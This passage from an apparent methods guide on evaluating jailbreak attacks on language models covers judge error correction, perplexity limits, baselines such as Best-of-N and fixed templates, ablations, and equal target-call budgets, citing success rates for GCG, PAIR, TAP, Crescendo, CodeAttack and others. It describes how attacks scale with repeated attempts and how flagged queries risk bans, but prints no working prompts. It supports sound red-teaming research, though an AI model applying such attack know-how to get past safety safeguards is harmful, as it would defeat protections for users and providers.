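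Those last figures are so low partly because people labelled only the responses that another judge had already accepted, which left out the obvious refusals that are easy to grade. The figures suggest that the classifier has trouble with the doubtful cases that can separate one attack from another, but they don't show that it is no better than chance on ordinary test data.

Better judges exist. In Mu's comparison of six, the best was JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly accepted 5.8% of the failures in one dataset and 3.9% in the other. The first dataset comes from the team that built JADES, although JADES also did best on the second. Even with a good judge, a researcher should check each method separately:

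1. Take a random sample of responses from each method on each target, including responses that the judge rejected.
2. Have at least two people label them without knowing which method produced them, as Boreiko and colleagues did.
3. Calculate and report the TPR and FPR for each method.
4. If the rates differ noticeably, correct the scores.

For the correction, the researcher solves the judge-error formula for α:

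α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. For method B in the library, it gives (0.445 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.30, the true rate. In practice the result is less exact because the error rates are also estimates. If people label only 50 failures and the judge accepts 10% of them, the standard error of the FPR is about 4 percentage points. The correction also becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) implies this by requiring a judge that beats random guessing.

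Pooling the labels from all methods saves work but hides any differences in the judge's error rates between methods. *ATTCK-R* checks its judge on 300 conversations from eight pairings of attacker and target. It estimates a single FPR of 0.12 and a single false-negative rate of 0.15, and uses these to derive an error margin of about 2.5 points in the ASR. But by the formula above, a judge with those rates would give a method with a true rate of 10% a score of about 19%. The margin would hold only for true rates between roughly 35% and 54%.

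It takes less labelling to check only the responses that the judge accepted. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) does this for up to 100 responses per attack method. If the judge accepted m responses to a request, and a share q of accepted responses is actually harmful, the chance that at least one of the m is harmful is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. Averaging this over all requests gives a corrected ASR. For one attack and target, the judge's ASR was 36.7%, while the human labels gave 11.7%. This method can't recover successes that the judge missed, so it may be unfair to an attack whose successes are hard to recognise.

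When the number of attempts is large, the check should cover the whole procedure, including the step that selects a response. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend computing the final score with a different judge from the one that guides the attack. Otherwise the attack may come to exploit that judge's mistakes, and the final score will count them as successes. A vote among several judges is not a reliable substitute for human labels, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

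### The same limit on the prompt

The threat model may also restrict the prompt itself. GCG tends to produce nonsense strings that a simple filter could block, while PAIR writes ordinary sentences. The comparison is unequal if only one of the attacks has to produce readable text, a problem that also arose in older research on text attacks. Boreiko and colleagues addressed it by applying the same limit to every attack.

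Their limit uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens, or bigram, occurs in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The probability that one token follows another is the count of the pair divided by the count of the first token, with a small adjustment for pairs that never occur. For any eight tokens in a row, w₁ to w₈, the perplexity is

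[1/P(w₂|w₁) × 1/P(w₃|w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈|w₇)]^(1/7).

A prompt is allowed only if every such window stays below 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of natural text meets. This limit permits quite odd writing but not typical GCG output. It is the same for every target because it comes from a fixed table of counts, whereas a limit based on each target's own perplexity would change from model to model.

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models, with the same 300 requests, system prompt and judge. Besides GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, they included PRS, which combines a fixed template with a random search for a suffix, and BEAST, which builds a suffix token by token. The filter blocked nearly all the original GCG and PRS prompts. If the team had stopped there, the attacks that write readable text would have won. Instead, it modified every attack to consider only prompts that pass the filter,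 and averaged the results over the ten models:

| Attack | ASR without the limit | ASR when adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The order stays the same. PRS wins by a wide margin, so its advantage doesn't depend on nonsense text. GCG's lead over AutoDAN is much less secure, since AutoDAN did better on four of the ten models. The attacks faced the same limit on the prompt, but they used different amounts of computation because each kept its own stopping rule.

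A limit like this should match the defence or the users the researcher has in mind. At a stricter threshold, which 95% of natural text passes, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B, but that threshold would also block more ordinary messages. Even the looser limit rejected 29% of the test requests in German and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English and none in Chinese.

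## Include repeated sampling, fixed templates and the method without its new part

Once the test conditions are fixed, the researcher should compare the new method with published rivals and with five simple baselines that many papers leave out. Each baseline tests whether something mundane, such as easy requests or a large number of attempts, explains a high success rate. The table lists the baselines in rough order of the resources they need, with the librarian's chatbot as the example. K is the number of target calls per request that the new method may use.

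| Baseline | In the library | What a win over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The plain request, once | Ask who did it | The target wasn't going to answer anyway |
| The plain request, K times | Ask the same question K times | The gain doesn't come from extra attempts alone |
| Best-of-N | Ask K times, with different random typing errors each time | The method does better than blind changes to the wording |
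| A fixed set of known templates | Put the question into each of ten published patterns | The search finds something that a list of old tricks doesn't |
| The new method without its new part | Run everything except the part that the paper introduces | The new part causes the gain |

The first four need no attacker model, so even a small team can usually afford them.

### The plain request, once and K times

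Sampling a single response to each unmodified request shows how much of the ASR is present without an attack, which can be a lot. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an evaluation by Chu and others, who tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models with 160 supposedly harmful requests. Without a jailbreak, the requests succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% of the time on Vicuna 7B. In a few categories, including adult content, the rate reached 80% or more. One of the adult-content requests was a harmless one for tips on using dating apps.

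This explanation can account for much less on other sets of requests. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent 159 HarmBench requests to commercial models. When each request was sent once, unchanged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with none.

Sending a plain request once is a fair baseline only for a method that also gets one attempt. In the evaluation by Chu and others, each jailbreak had about 50 attempts at a request, while the plain request had one. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore sent the same 160 requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the original evaluation, and collected 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had a published success rate of 88%, give or take 4 points, and most of the others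 were below 60%.

A small chance of success per attempt is enough to produce such a result. Suppose that 31% of the requests always succeed and that all the others have the same chance on each attempt. If that chance is about 2.8%, the K-attempt formula gives a total success rate of 83% after 50 attempts.

The experiment has several limits. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from Chu and others, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable, although they expected the two judges to agree in most cases. With 50 responses per request, even a low false-positive rate could have raised their figure noticeably. Llama 2 dates from 2023. A temperature of 2.0 is very high, and people using a public chat window generally can't choose it.

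Plain repetition did much worse in the tests by Hughes and colleagues. They compared 500 plain repeats at temperature 1 with 500 Best-of-N attempts on three commercial models. Best-of-N succeeded on 24%, 56% and 68% of the requests, 3.5 to 22 times the rate for plain repeats, so plain repetition succeeded on somewhere between 3% and 19%. At temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives the same answer, 500 repeats succeeded on hardly more requests than a single attempt.

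The two experiments differ in their models, requests, temperatures and judges, so we can't tell which difference matters most. Plain repetition could be strong or weak on a new target, so a researcher has to test it there. The researcher should use a temperature that the threat model allows. If the attacker can choose the temperature, the researcher can pick the best value on a separate set of requests.

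### How Best-of-N grows with the number of attempts

Best-of-N randomly changes the prompt's wording on every attempt, so it gets varied responses even from a target that always answers the same prompt the same way. When Hughes and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, Best-of-N's success rate on text fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Best-of-N is therefore the more useful form of repeated sampling when the attacker cannot control the target's settings.

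Best-of-N is also cheap when run with few attempts. With 100 attempts per request, it reached a success rate of 50% on GPT-4o for about $9, and 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 10,000 attempts, the rates were 89% and 78%. Hughes and colleagues checked every apparent success by hand, but counted incomplete answers if they contained relevant information. A team with a stricter judge should rerun the method rather than copy these numbers.

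Hughes and colleagues found that the growth roughly follows a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants for a given model. On a graph with logarithmic scales, −log(ASR) falls in a straight line. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR) is 0.89 at 100 attempts and 0.25 at 10,000, using natural logarithms. A hundredfold increase in attempts thus divides it by about 3.6, and a tenfold increase by about 1.9. At 1,000 attempts it should be about 0.47, which corresponds to an ASR of 62%.

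This steady growth makes the choice of budget important. A new method that beats 100 attempts of Best-of-N on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 15 points would probably still lose to 1,000 attempts. Whether an attacker could make 1,000 attempts depends on the threat model.

Best-of-N can reach a high success rate with prompts that usually fail when they are sent again. Hughes and colleagues took text prompts that had succeeded once and sent each of them another 100 times at temperature 1. On average, the prompts worked again only about 30% of the time, from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so many of the original successes were due to chance. A new method could tie with Best-of-N on success within K attempts and still be more useful if its prompts worked nearly every time. To show this, the researcher would need to resend the successful prompts from both methods and report how often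 they work again.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Running Best-of-N with a large budget can be expensive even though each attempt is simple. For 159 requests, 1,000 attempts each come to 159,000 target calls. Feng and colleagues developed a method called SABER that estimates the result from a tenth of that number:

1. Make n attempts at each request and count the successes.
2. Use the counts to estimate how the chance of success per attempt varies between requests. SABER assumes that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The distribution has two parameters, α and β.
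3. Extend the success rate observed at n attempts to a larger number N.

The formula for the last step is

predicted ASR at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α.

The term (1 − ASR at n) is the share of requests that have not succeeded after n attempts, and the last factor shrinks it as the budget grows. The rate depends on α. A small α means that many requests are close to impossible, so extra attempts achieve little. If 80% of the requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the remaining 20% should shrink to 20% × 0.1^0.4, or about 8%, by 1,000 attempts, which gives a predicted ASR of about 92%.

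Feng and colleagues tested this with three attacks, two targets and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler approach, which puts each request's observed success rate into the K-attempt formula, had a mean error of 12.04 points. It treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed, when the real chance might be one in 300.

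Random changes to the text reached 92.6% on GPT-4.1-mini, where SABER had predicted 89.4% and the simpler approach 77.2%. SABER's largest error in the twelve combinations was about 6 points. A predicted baseline can therefore show that a new method is far ahead or far behind, but confirming a lead of 3 points requires the full run.

SABER can also estimate how many attempts a baseline needs to reach a given ASR. From 200 attempts per request, it predicted that random changes to the text would reach 95% ASR on Llama 3.1 8B after 466 attempts, and the true number was 484. For a trained attacker on the same model, it predicted 382 and the true number was 320.

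Predictions over a longer range are less reliable. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the growth follows a fixed power law. In Biroli's data, the exponent, which describes how quickly the share of unbroken requests falls, rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. Biroli proposes a model with five parameters, fits it to at most 100 variations of each request, and predicts the results up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, this model's estimates of the share of unbroken requests were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 2 for the law behind SABER. But on the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

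Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing the prompt's letters. The success rates also depended heavily on the judge. One judge flagged 4.4% of responses as unsafe, and another flagged 0.3% of the same responses. In a blind check, a human agreed with only 14% of the more lenient judge's flags. The comparison between the two laws came out the same way with both judges, but the absolute rates mean little.

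### New variations or repeated responses

A researcher who runs Best-of-N with K target calls has to decide whether to try K variations once each or fewer variations several times each.

Suppose that half of the possible variations of a request have a 20% chance of success per response and the other half have none. Ten target calls then give these results:

| How the ten calls are spent | Chance of at least one success |
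|---|---|
| Ten variations, one response each | 65% |
| Two variations, five responses each | 56% |
| One variation, ten responses | 45% |

The best-of-N baseline should normally use one response per variation, because making a new variation takes almost no compute. If the variations are random and independent, using a new one for every call is never worse on average, since more responses to a variation that can't work are wasted and a new one might work.

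The answer can change when a new variation takes more time or compute than another response, for example because an attacker model has to write it. Under Biroli's model, a few repeated responses are almost as good as new variations, up to a limit that depends on the target. The fitted limit is about 2 responses for Llama 3.1 8B and 15 for Gemma 2 9B. When new prompts take more effort than responses, an attacker should therefore sample each prompt several times before writing the next.

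A baseline such as PAIR normally collects one response to each prompt. If a new method samples every prompt five times, its gain over PAIR may come from the extra sampling. The researcher can check this by letting PAIR sample each prompt five times too, within the same total budget.

### A fixed set of known templates

Templates need no search, and on an undefended target they can be much stronger than Best-of-N. *Depth, Not Breadth* compares Best-of-N with a published template that rewrites every request into the same format. On three open models without added defences, the template succeeded in about half of all individual responses, compared with 4% to 17% for Best-of-N. For requests that succeeded at all, the template typically needed fewer than two attempts, while Best-of-N needed 11 to 25.

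With 100 attempts, this difference shrank to a few percentage points on two of the models, where the template succeeded on 95% and 96% of the requests and Best-of-N on 89% and 92%. A large gap remained only on Gemma 2 9B, where the template succeeded on 97% and Best-of-N on 62%. A researcher who ran only Best-of-N, with a budget of two or three calls, would have had a very weak baseline on all three models.

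The choice of templates can make the comparison unfair. Ten variants of one pattern make a weaker baseline than ten different patterns, and templates that the developer has already blocked make an even weaker one. The researcher should choose the set before seeing any results on the test requests, draw it from several types of attack and include the strongest published templates that the threat model permits. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the chance of at least one success generally rises with the number of options, so the researcher should also report how many templates the set contains.

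Each response counts towards the budget. With 50 target calls and ten templates, the baseline can collect five responses per template. Stopping after ten calls would give the new method five times as many attempts.

### Remove the new part and keep the budget

Unlike the four baselines so far, an ablation compares the method with a version of itself that lacks the new part. It usually takes the most resources of the five, because it needs the whole system, but it shows most directly whether the paper's own idea is responsible for the result.

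Simply deleting a part can break the rest of the system, which makes the part look more important than it is. It is usually better to replace it with the simplest thing that does the same job:

- If the new part is feedback from the target, let the same attacker model write K prompts without seeing any responses.
- If it is a learned way of choosing between strategies, choose at random.
- If it is a large pool of strategies, use one strategy and sample from it repeatedly.
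- If it is a conversation, put the same content into a single message, and separately try K unrelated single messages.
- If it is special training for the attacker model, use the same model before that training.

The method without its new part should get the same budget as the full method. If the new part used 20 target calls per request, the researcher should spend those calls on further attempts. Otherwise the comparison again mixes the effect of the new part with the effect of more attempts.

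Spreading an attack over several messages can seem essential to its success when it isn't. *M2S* (2025) took multi-message attacks carried out by people and condensed each into a single prompt. The condensed versions generally remained effective, and many worked better than the originals. If a paper attributes a method's success to gradual conversation, it should test whether the same material works in a single prompt.

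When a method has two new parts, removing them one at a time may not be enough, because a part that matters against one defence can easily look useless against another. *Depth, Not Breadth* tested a template and random variation in all four combinations on Llama 3.1 8B, behind two different defences: SAGE, which instructs the target to assess each request before answering it, and a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests. Against SAGE, the template made the difference, raising the number of successful requests from 7 to 67 out of 100 with the type of variation held constant. Against the classifier, the variation mattered, raising the number from 13 to 57 with the template held constant.

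### What remained of a 57-point lead

The most thorough example of this kind of testing is a benchmark from May 2026. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, took apart five attacks that work through conversation:

- Crescendo follows one fixed strategy and writes each message in the light of the conversation so far.
- CoA (Chain of Attack) prepares a sequence of messages in advance and revises them according to how close the responses are to the goal.
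- FITD (Foot-in-the-Door) also prepares a sequence, and adds intermediate steps when the target refuses.
- ActorBreaker prepares several sequences from different starting points and switches to another if one fails.
- XTeaming generates a pool of strategies, writes its messages as it goes along, and restarts with a new strategy after a failure.

All five attacks used the same attacker model, Qwen2.5-32B, and the same 159 HarmBench requests. Zhang and colleagues first ran each attack using settings based on its original paper, with up to 50 exchanges with the target per request. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges and three retries per message, with no restarts.

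They also varied the judge. In the first runs, CoA and FITD each used their own yes-or-no judge, while the other three used a judge with a five-point scale. For a stricter measure, the team counted a success only if all three judges agreed. The results for GPT-5 show how much these two changes matter:

| Attack on GPT-5 | Own budget, own judge | Equal budget, own judge | Own budget, all three judges | Equal budget, all three judges |
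|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

CoA leads Crescendo by 57 points with its original settings, but trails it by 7 when both methods use the same budget and judges. Crescendo's success rate hardly changes, because it didn't depend on a large budget or a lenient judge. Its rank still rises from last to second, behind XTeaming.

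The table also shows why CoA scored so highly. Equal budgets alone cut its success rate by 35 points, and stricter judging alone cut it by 60. The change of judge accounts for nearly all of FITD's drop. Fewer than half as many of FITD's attacks counted as successful under CoA's judge as under FITD's own, which suggests that FITD's judge was too closely suited to its own attack. XTeaming lost more from the smaller budget than from the change of judges.

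The final column is also an imperfect measure. All three judges ran on GPT-4o, so they may share some errors, and requiring all of them to agree may exclude real successes. The limit of ten exchanges also disadvantages attacks that rely on restarting, and a different threat model could justify a higher limit. CoA's 11.3% and Crescendo's 18.3% are about 18 and 29 successful requests. This 7-point gap is much weaker evidence for Crescendo than the original 57-point gap seemed to be against it. However, Crescendo came first of the five on the other three targets.

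Zhang and colleagues then tested which parts of an attack produce its success. Starting with Crescendo against GPT-4o, they replaced one part at a time with the equivalent part from another attack, keeping the best version after each stage. They first replaced the part that writes the messages, then the part that revises failed messages, and finally the part that decides when to retry or move on. The message writer made by far the largest difference, and Crescendo's was the best. The other two parts brought moderate gains.

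The team had to change some parts in order to swap them. For instance, they replaced CoA's ability to go back to an earlier message with a simple retry, and kept only one of FITD's two ways of revising. A part may therefore have done badly because it no longer worked as its inventors intended. Still, the results led to a better attack, which combined Crescendo's message writer with XTeaming's revision and control and beat both of those methods on 19 of 21 targets.

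Another experiment tested whether XTeaming needs its pool of strategies. The team ran the message writers of Crescendo and XTeaming up to 15 times on each request, keeping revision and control the same for both. XTeaming used a new strategy from its pool each time, while Crescendo kept its one strategy and relied on random variation in the attacker model's output. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs and XTeaming improved more slowly, but they ended at similar levels.

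The pool of strategies produced slightly more varied opening messages, but most of that difference disappeared over whole conversations, perhaps because every conversation eventually has to approach the same harmful request. A paper that presents such a pool as its main advance should therefore include a baseline that samples one fixed strategy just as often.

### When the simple baselines fail

One objection to this list is that simple methods may work only on weak targets. If Best-of-N never gets past a modern defence, beating it proves little and running it seems a waste of money.

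The evidence for using repeated sampling as a baseline is mixed. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Best-of-N succeeded on 62% to 92% of requests within 100 attempts on the three undefended models. With SAGE defending the models, Best-of-N succeeded on 3% of requests on one and none on the other two, so any method with a few successes would have beaten it.

Best-of-N can be more competitive when it is given more attempts. Hughes and colleagues reached a 52% success rate with 10,000 attempts against circuit breakers, a defence built into a model's training. The later NeurIPS version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports that the method is also effective against o1, a reasoning model. A more elaborate attack doesn't necessarily work better on a strong target. When Zhang and colleagues attacked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Crescendo succeeded on 30.8% of the requests with its single strategy, while the more elaborate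 XTeaming succeeded on 3.1%. Crescendo still needs an attacker model, so it isn't as simple as the first four baselines.

One simple baseline's failure is also little evidence that others will fail. In the same SAGE experiment, the fixed template succeeded in less than 5% of individual responses on each model. When the researchers sent it 100 times per request, it succeeded at least once on 67%, 22% and 15% of the requests across the three models. This is a fixed template with repeated sampling, which any researcher could run as a baseline, but they present it as a new combination of two attacks and describe the result as 9 to 68 times the sum of its parts. One of those parts is the template with a single attempt, so much of the increase comes from the other 99 attempts. The success rates also overstate how serious the answers were, because only 24, 8 and 1 of the 100 requests produced answers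 with specific, usable detail.

A claim of higher ASR therefore requires beating the simple baselines, but that isn't enough to establish it. If a method loses to plain repetition at the same budget, its added components haven't raised the success rate, though they may have other benefits. Even a method that beats repetition may lose to a stronger rival or to an untested combination of simple methods. For example, on Llama 3.1 8B behind SAGE, a new method that succeeded on 40 of the 100 requests would beat Best-of-N by 37 points but lose to the repeated template by 27.

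## Give every method the same number of calls to the target

An attacker who sees only the target's outputs has to send it prompts and collect responses. Some methods also need an attacker model, or another model to practise on, but all of them call the target, so target calls are the natural unit for a first budget.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons for comparing methods by target calls. Researchers can count these calls exactly but can only estimate the computation inside a commercial model. Providers also limit calls, through quotas and by acting against abuse, so an attack that needs 1,000 of them may be stopped before it finishes. OpenAI may permanently close an account if violations continue after a warning, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy among the reasons for a ban.

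### What counts as a call

Every response from the target counts as one call, including refusals. The Fair-ASR protocol also settles some less obvious cases:

- Responses that a filter blocks count.
- Calls to the target during a warm-up or exploration phase count.
- Ten responses in one batch count as ten calls.
- Calls to the attacker model or the judge don't count, and go into separate records.

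Papers are hard to compare when they don't report calls to the target separately from other calls. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports 7.9 queries per successful jailbreak for its own method, 26.4 for TAP and 35.3 for PAIR. The figures for TAP and PAIR include calls to the attacker model, so a reader can't tell how often either method called the target.

Calls to a different model during practice don't count toward the limit. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) let AutoDAN-Turbo build a library of 55 strategies by attacking Llama 2 7B, then gave it ten calls per request to each target. The practice made no calls to those targets, so it is correct to leave it out of the count, but a paper should still report it.

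Some calls are also riskier for the attacker than others. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) studies attacks on classifiers that screen out malware and other bad data. A flagged query is riskier than an accepted one because it can lead to throttling or suspension. The paper's new attacks cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, although some needed many more queries in total. The share of flagged calls can differ even between versions of one attack. When He and colleagues ran two versions of their own attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the service's filter blocked 15% of the calls from one and 40% from the other. A paper should therefore report blocked calls as well as the total.

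### Success at every budget

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack. According to a judge that followed the StrongREJECT rubric, none succeeded with one call each, but half succeeded within 100 calls. Reporting only one of these figures would be misleading.

A budget curve shows both, and everything in between. Let Tᵢ be the number of the call on which request i first succeeds. The success rate within B calls is

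ASR@B = (number of requests with Tᵢ ≤ B) / n,

where n is the number of requests. The curve plots this rate for every B up to some maximum. A second measure, average calls to success, counts Tᵢ calls for a request that succeeds within the budget and B calls for one that doesn't:

average calls = (1/n) × Σ min(Tᵢ, B).

Suppose the librarian allows ten calls per novel. Her method extracts 20 culprits on the first call and 20 more on the fourth, and fails on the other 60. The curve is at 20% for the first three calls and at 40% from the fourth. The average is (20 × 1 + 20 × 4 + 60 × 10) / 100 = 7 calls.

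Despite the measure's name, failures contribute six of those seven calls, so the result depends heavily on the maximum budget. Averaging over successes alone would give 2.5, but a method could improve that figure by giving up on difficult requests. An average over successes can also hide a very wide spread. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which describes a prompt-injection competition, reports how many attempts successful teams made before their first success. The average was 89 against one type of defence and 506 against another, with spreads of ±426 and ±948.

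One recorded run can supply the whole curve if the researcher saves every response in order. But cutting off a long run can be unfair to a method that would have used its calls differently if it had fewer of them. Tan and colleagues compared attacks at 5, 10, 20 and 40 calls using the first part of longer runs. They had set up PAIR with 30 parallel streams of up to three prompts each. If the streams advance together, PAIR's first ten calls are all opening prompts, sent before it has revised anything. A separate run planned for ten calls would be a better baseline.

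Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a single score instead, because each extra call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. A success after K additional calls scores

1 − c × (K/N)²,

where N is the maximum number of additional calls and c sets the size of the penalty. With their choice of c = 0.2, a success that uses the whole budget scores 0.8. The choice of c is a matter of judgement, and the maximum differs between methods: GCG had 250 steps and PAIR had 20. PAIR therefore loses as much for using 20 steps as GCG does for using 250. A curve avoids both problems, since readers can look up the budget they care about.

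### Eleven attacks with 100 calls each

He et al. applied their protocol to 11 attacks. Three used fixed templates (CodeAttack, CipherChat and DeepInception), one was Best-of-N, and the other seven used an attacker model. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and GPT-4o, all at temperature 0. Each attack had up to 100 calls for each of 200 HarmBench requests, and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, judged the responses.

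The ranking depended on the number of calls. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% at 100. The lead changed in the same way on a second set of 100 requests, from JailbreakBench. The table shows averages over the five targets.

| Calls per request | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
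| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

PAIR came last of eight methods at one call, third at five and sixth at 100.

On HarmBench, Best-of-N averaged 81.3% after 100 calls, more than every attack with an attacker model except ReNeLLM. But this average hides large differences between the targets:

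| Target, HarmBench requests | Best-of-N | TAP | Rainbow Teaming | ReNeLLM | CodeAttack, at most 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 91.5% | 96.0% | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 94.5% | 98.0% | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.0% | 58.0% | 72.5% | 99.5% | 89.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.0% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 85.0% | 63.0% | 98.5% | 89.0% |
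| Average | 81.3% | 70.3% | 65.9% | 98.7% | 90.7% |

Best-of-N's lead over TAP comes from the two gpt-oss models. On the other three targets, TAP averages 90.3% and Best-of-N 81.2%. CodeAttack was the strongest simple method. Its eight templates beat every method except ReNeLLM on average, using at most eight calls per request.

Small gaps in these tables are weak evidence that one method is better. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP's lead at five calls is 34 requests, while Best-of-N's lead at 100 calls is only nine. He and colleagues resampled the requests 2,000 times and found that the curves kept their general shape, although some methods' confidence intervals overlapped at particular budgets. Resampling the requests doesn't capture variation between runs, which may be considerable. Best-of-N doesn't use an attacker model, but its average falls from 81.3% to 78.4% in a second HarmBench table for which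 only the attacker model should have changed. On gpt-oss-20b, it falls from 92.0% to 85.5%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Newer targets and 20 calls

Best-of-N looks much worse in a second experiment from the same paper. This experiment kept the gpt-oss models and added GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each attack had 20 calls per JailbreakBench request. GPT-4o judged the responses, and only the top score on a five-point scale counted as a success.

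| Target, JailbreakBench requests | Best-of-N | TAP | ReNeLLM | CodeAttack, at most 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 33% | 60% | 96% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36% | 31% | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 50% | 31% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 12% | 54% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 43% | 21% | 11% |
| Average | 18.0% | 39.2% | 57.0% | 43.4% |

The budget and the judge changed along with the targets, so we can't conclude that simple methods worked on old models and fail on new ones. The two gpt-oss models allow a partial check. On the same JailbreakBench requests, Best-of-N succeeded on 79% and 74% with 100 calls and Llama Guard 4 as the judge, but on only 33% and 36% with 20 calls and GPT-4o as the judge. Newer targets can't explain that drop, because both tests used the same two models.

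TAP's success rates on these two models barely changed with a fifth of the calls, going from 56% and 31% to 60% and 31%. Fewer calls can't by themselves raise a success rate, so the change of judge or variation between runs must have offset some of the loss. The new judge may have suited TAP better than it suited Best-of-N.

So neither table settles whether simple methods are enough. In the first, simple methods have a generous budget and most of the targets are easy to break. The second shows that Best-of-N with 20 attempts is a weak baseline on recent commercial models, but it doesn't show how well Best-of-N would do on them with 100 or 1,000 attempts. Its results also depend on the simple method used, since CodeAttack beat TAP on average but lost to it on all three new targets.

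*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports results on stronger targets. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of 7,826 requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5, while a group of six static templates succeeded in 0.17% and 0.04% of attempts. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a whole TAP search counts as one attempt and each template counts separately. But even if every template success came from a different request, the templates would have succeeded on only about 1% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5. TAP's lead is real, but Franco didn't match the budgets or test repeated sampling.

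Repeated attempts can still succeed against recent models. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, reports that when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. In a coding setting, the success rate was still zero after 200 attempts.

### What equal calls leave unequal

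Giving every method the same number of calls doesn't guarantee that each baseline performs at its best. All the attacker models in the Fair-ASR study had about 7 billion parameters, which may handicap older methods designed around stronger models. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral-7B, AutoDAN's HarmBench average rose from 27.7% to 49.0%, but most other methods' averages changed much less. This shows that most of the results don't depend on one particular small model, but it doesn't show how the methods would do with a large one.

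Changing the attacker model can have a bigger effect. When Tan and colleagues replaced Mixtral-8x7B with the older Vicuna-13B, TAP's success rate within ten target calls fell from 76% to 32%, and PAIR's fell from 57% to 37%. TAP went from 19 percentage points ahead of PAIR to 5 points behind it.

Search settings matter too. He and colleagues ran PAIR as one chain of up to 100 revisions, so a chain that started badly might never recover, whereas Tan and colleagues' 30 streams offered many fresh starts. He and colleagues also sent each fixed template only once, at temperature 0, so the templates used less than their share of the calls. A higher temperature or small random changes would have let them use the rest.

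The choice of judge is another weakness. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that a guard classifier and a rubric-based judge differed by up to 40 points on a version of CodeAttack, because the classifier can flag a response that repeats the harmful request but is otherwise harmless. Llama Guard 4 may make similar mistakes, so the 90.7% for CodeAttack needs to be checked against human labels.

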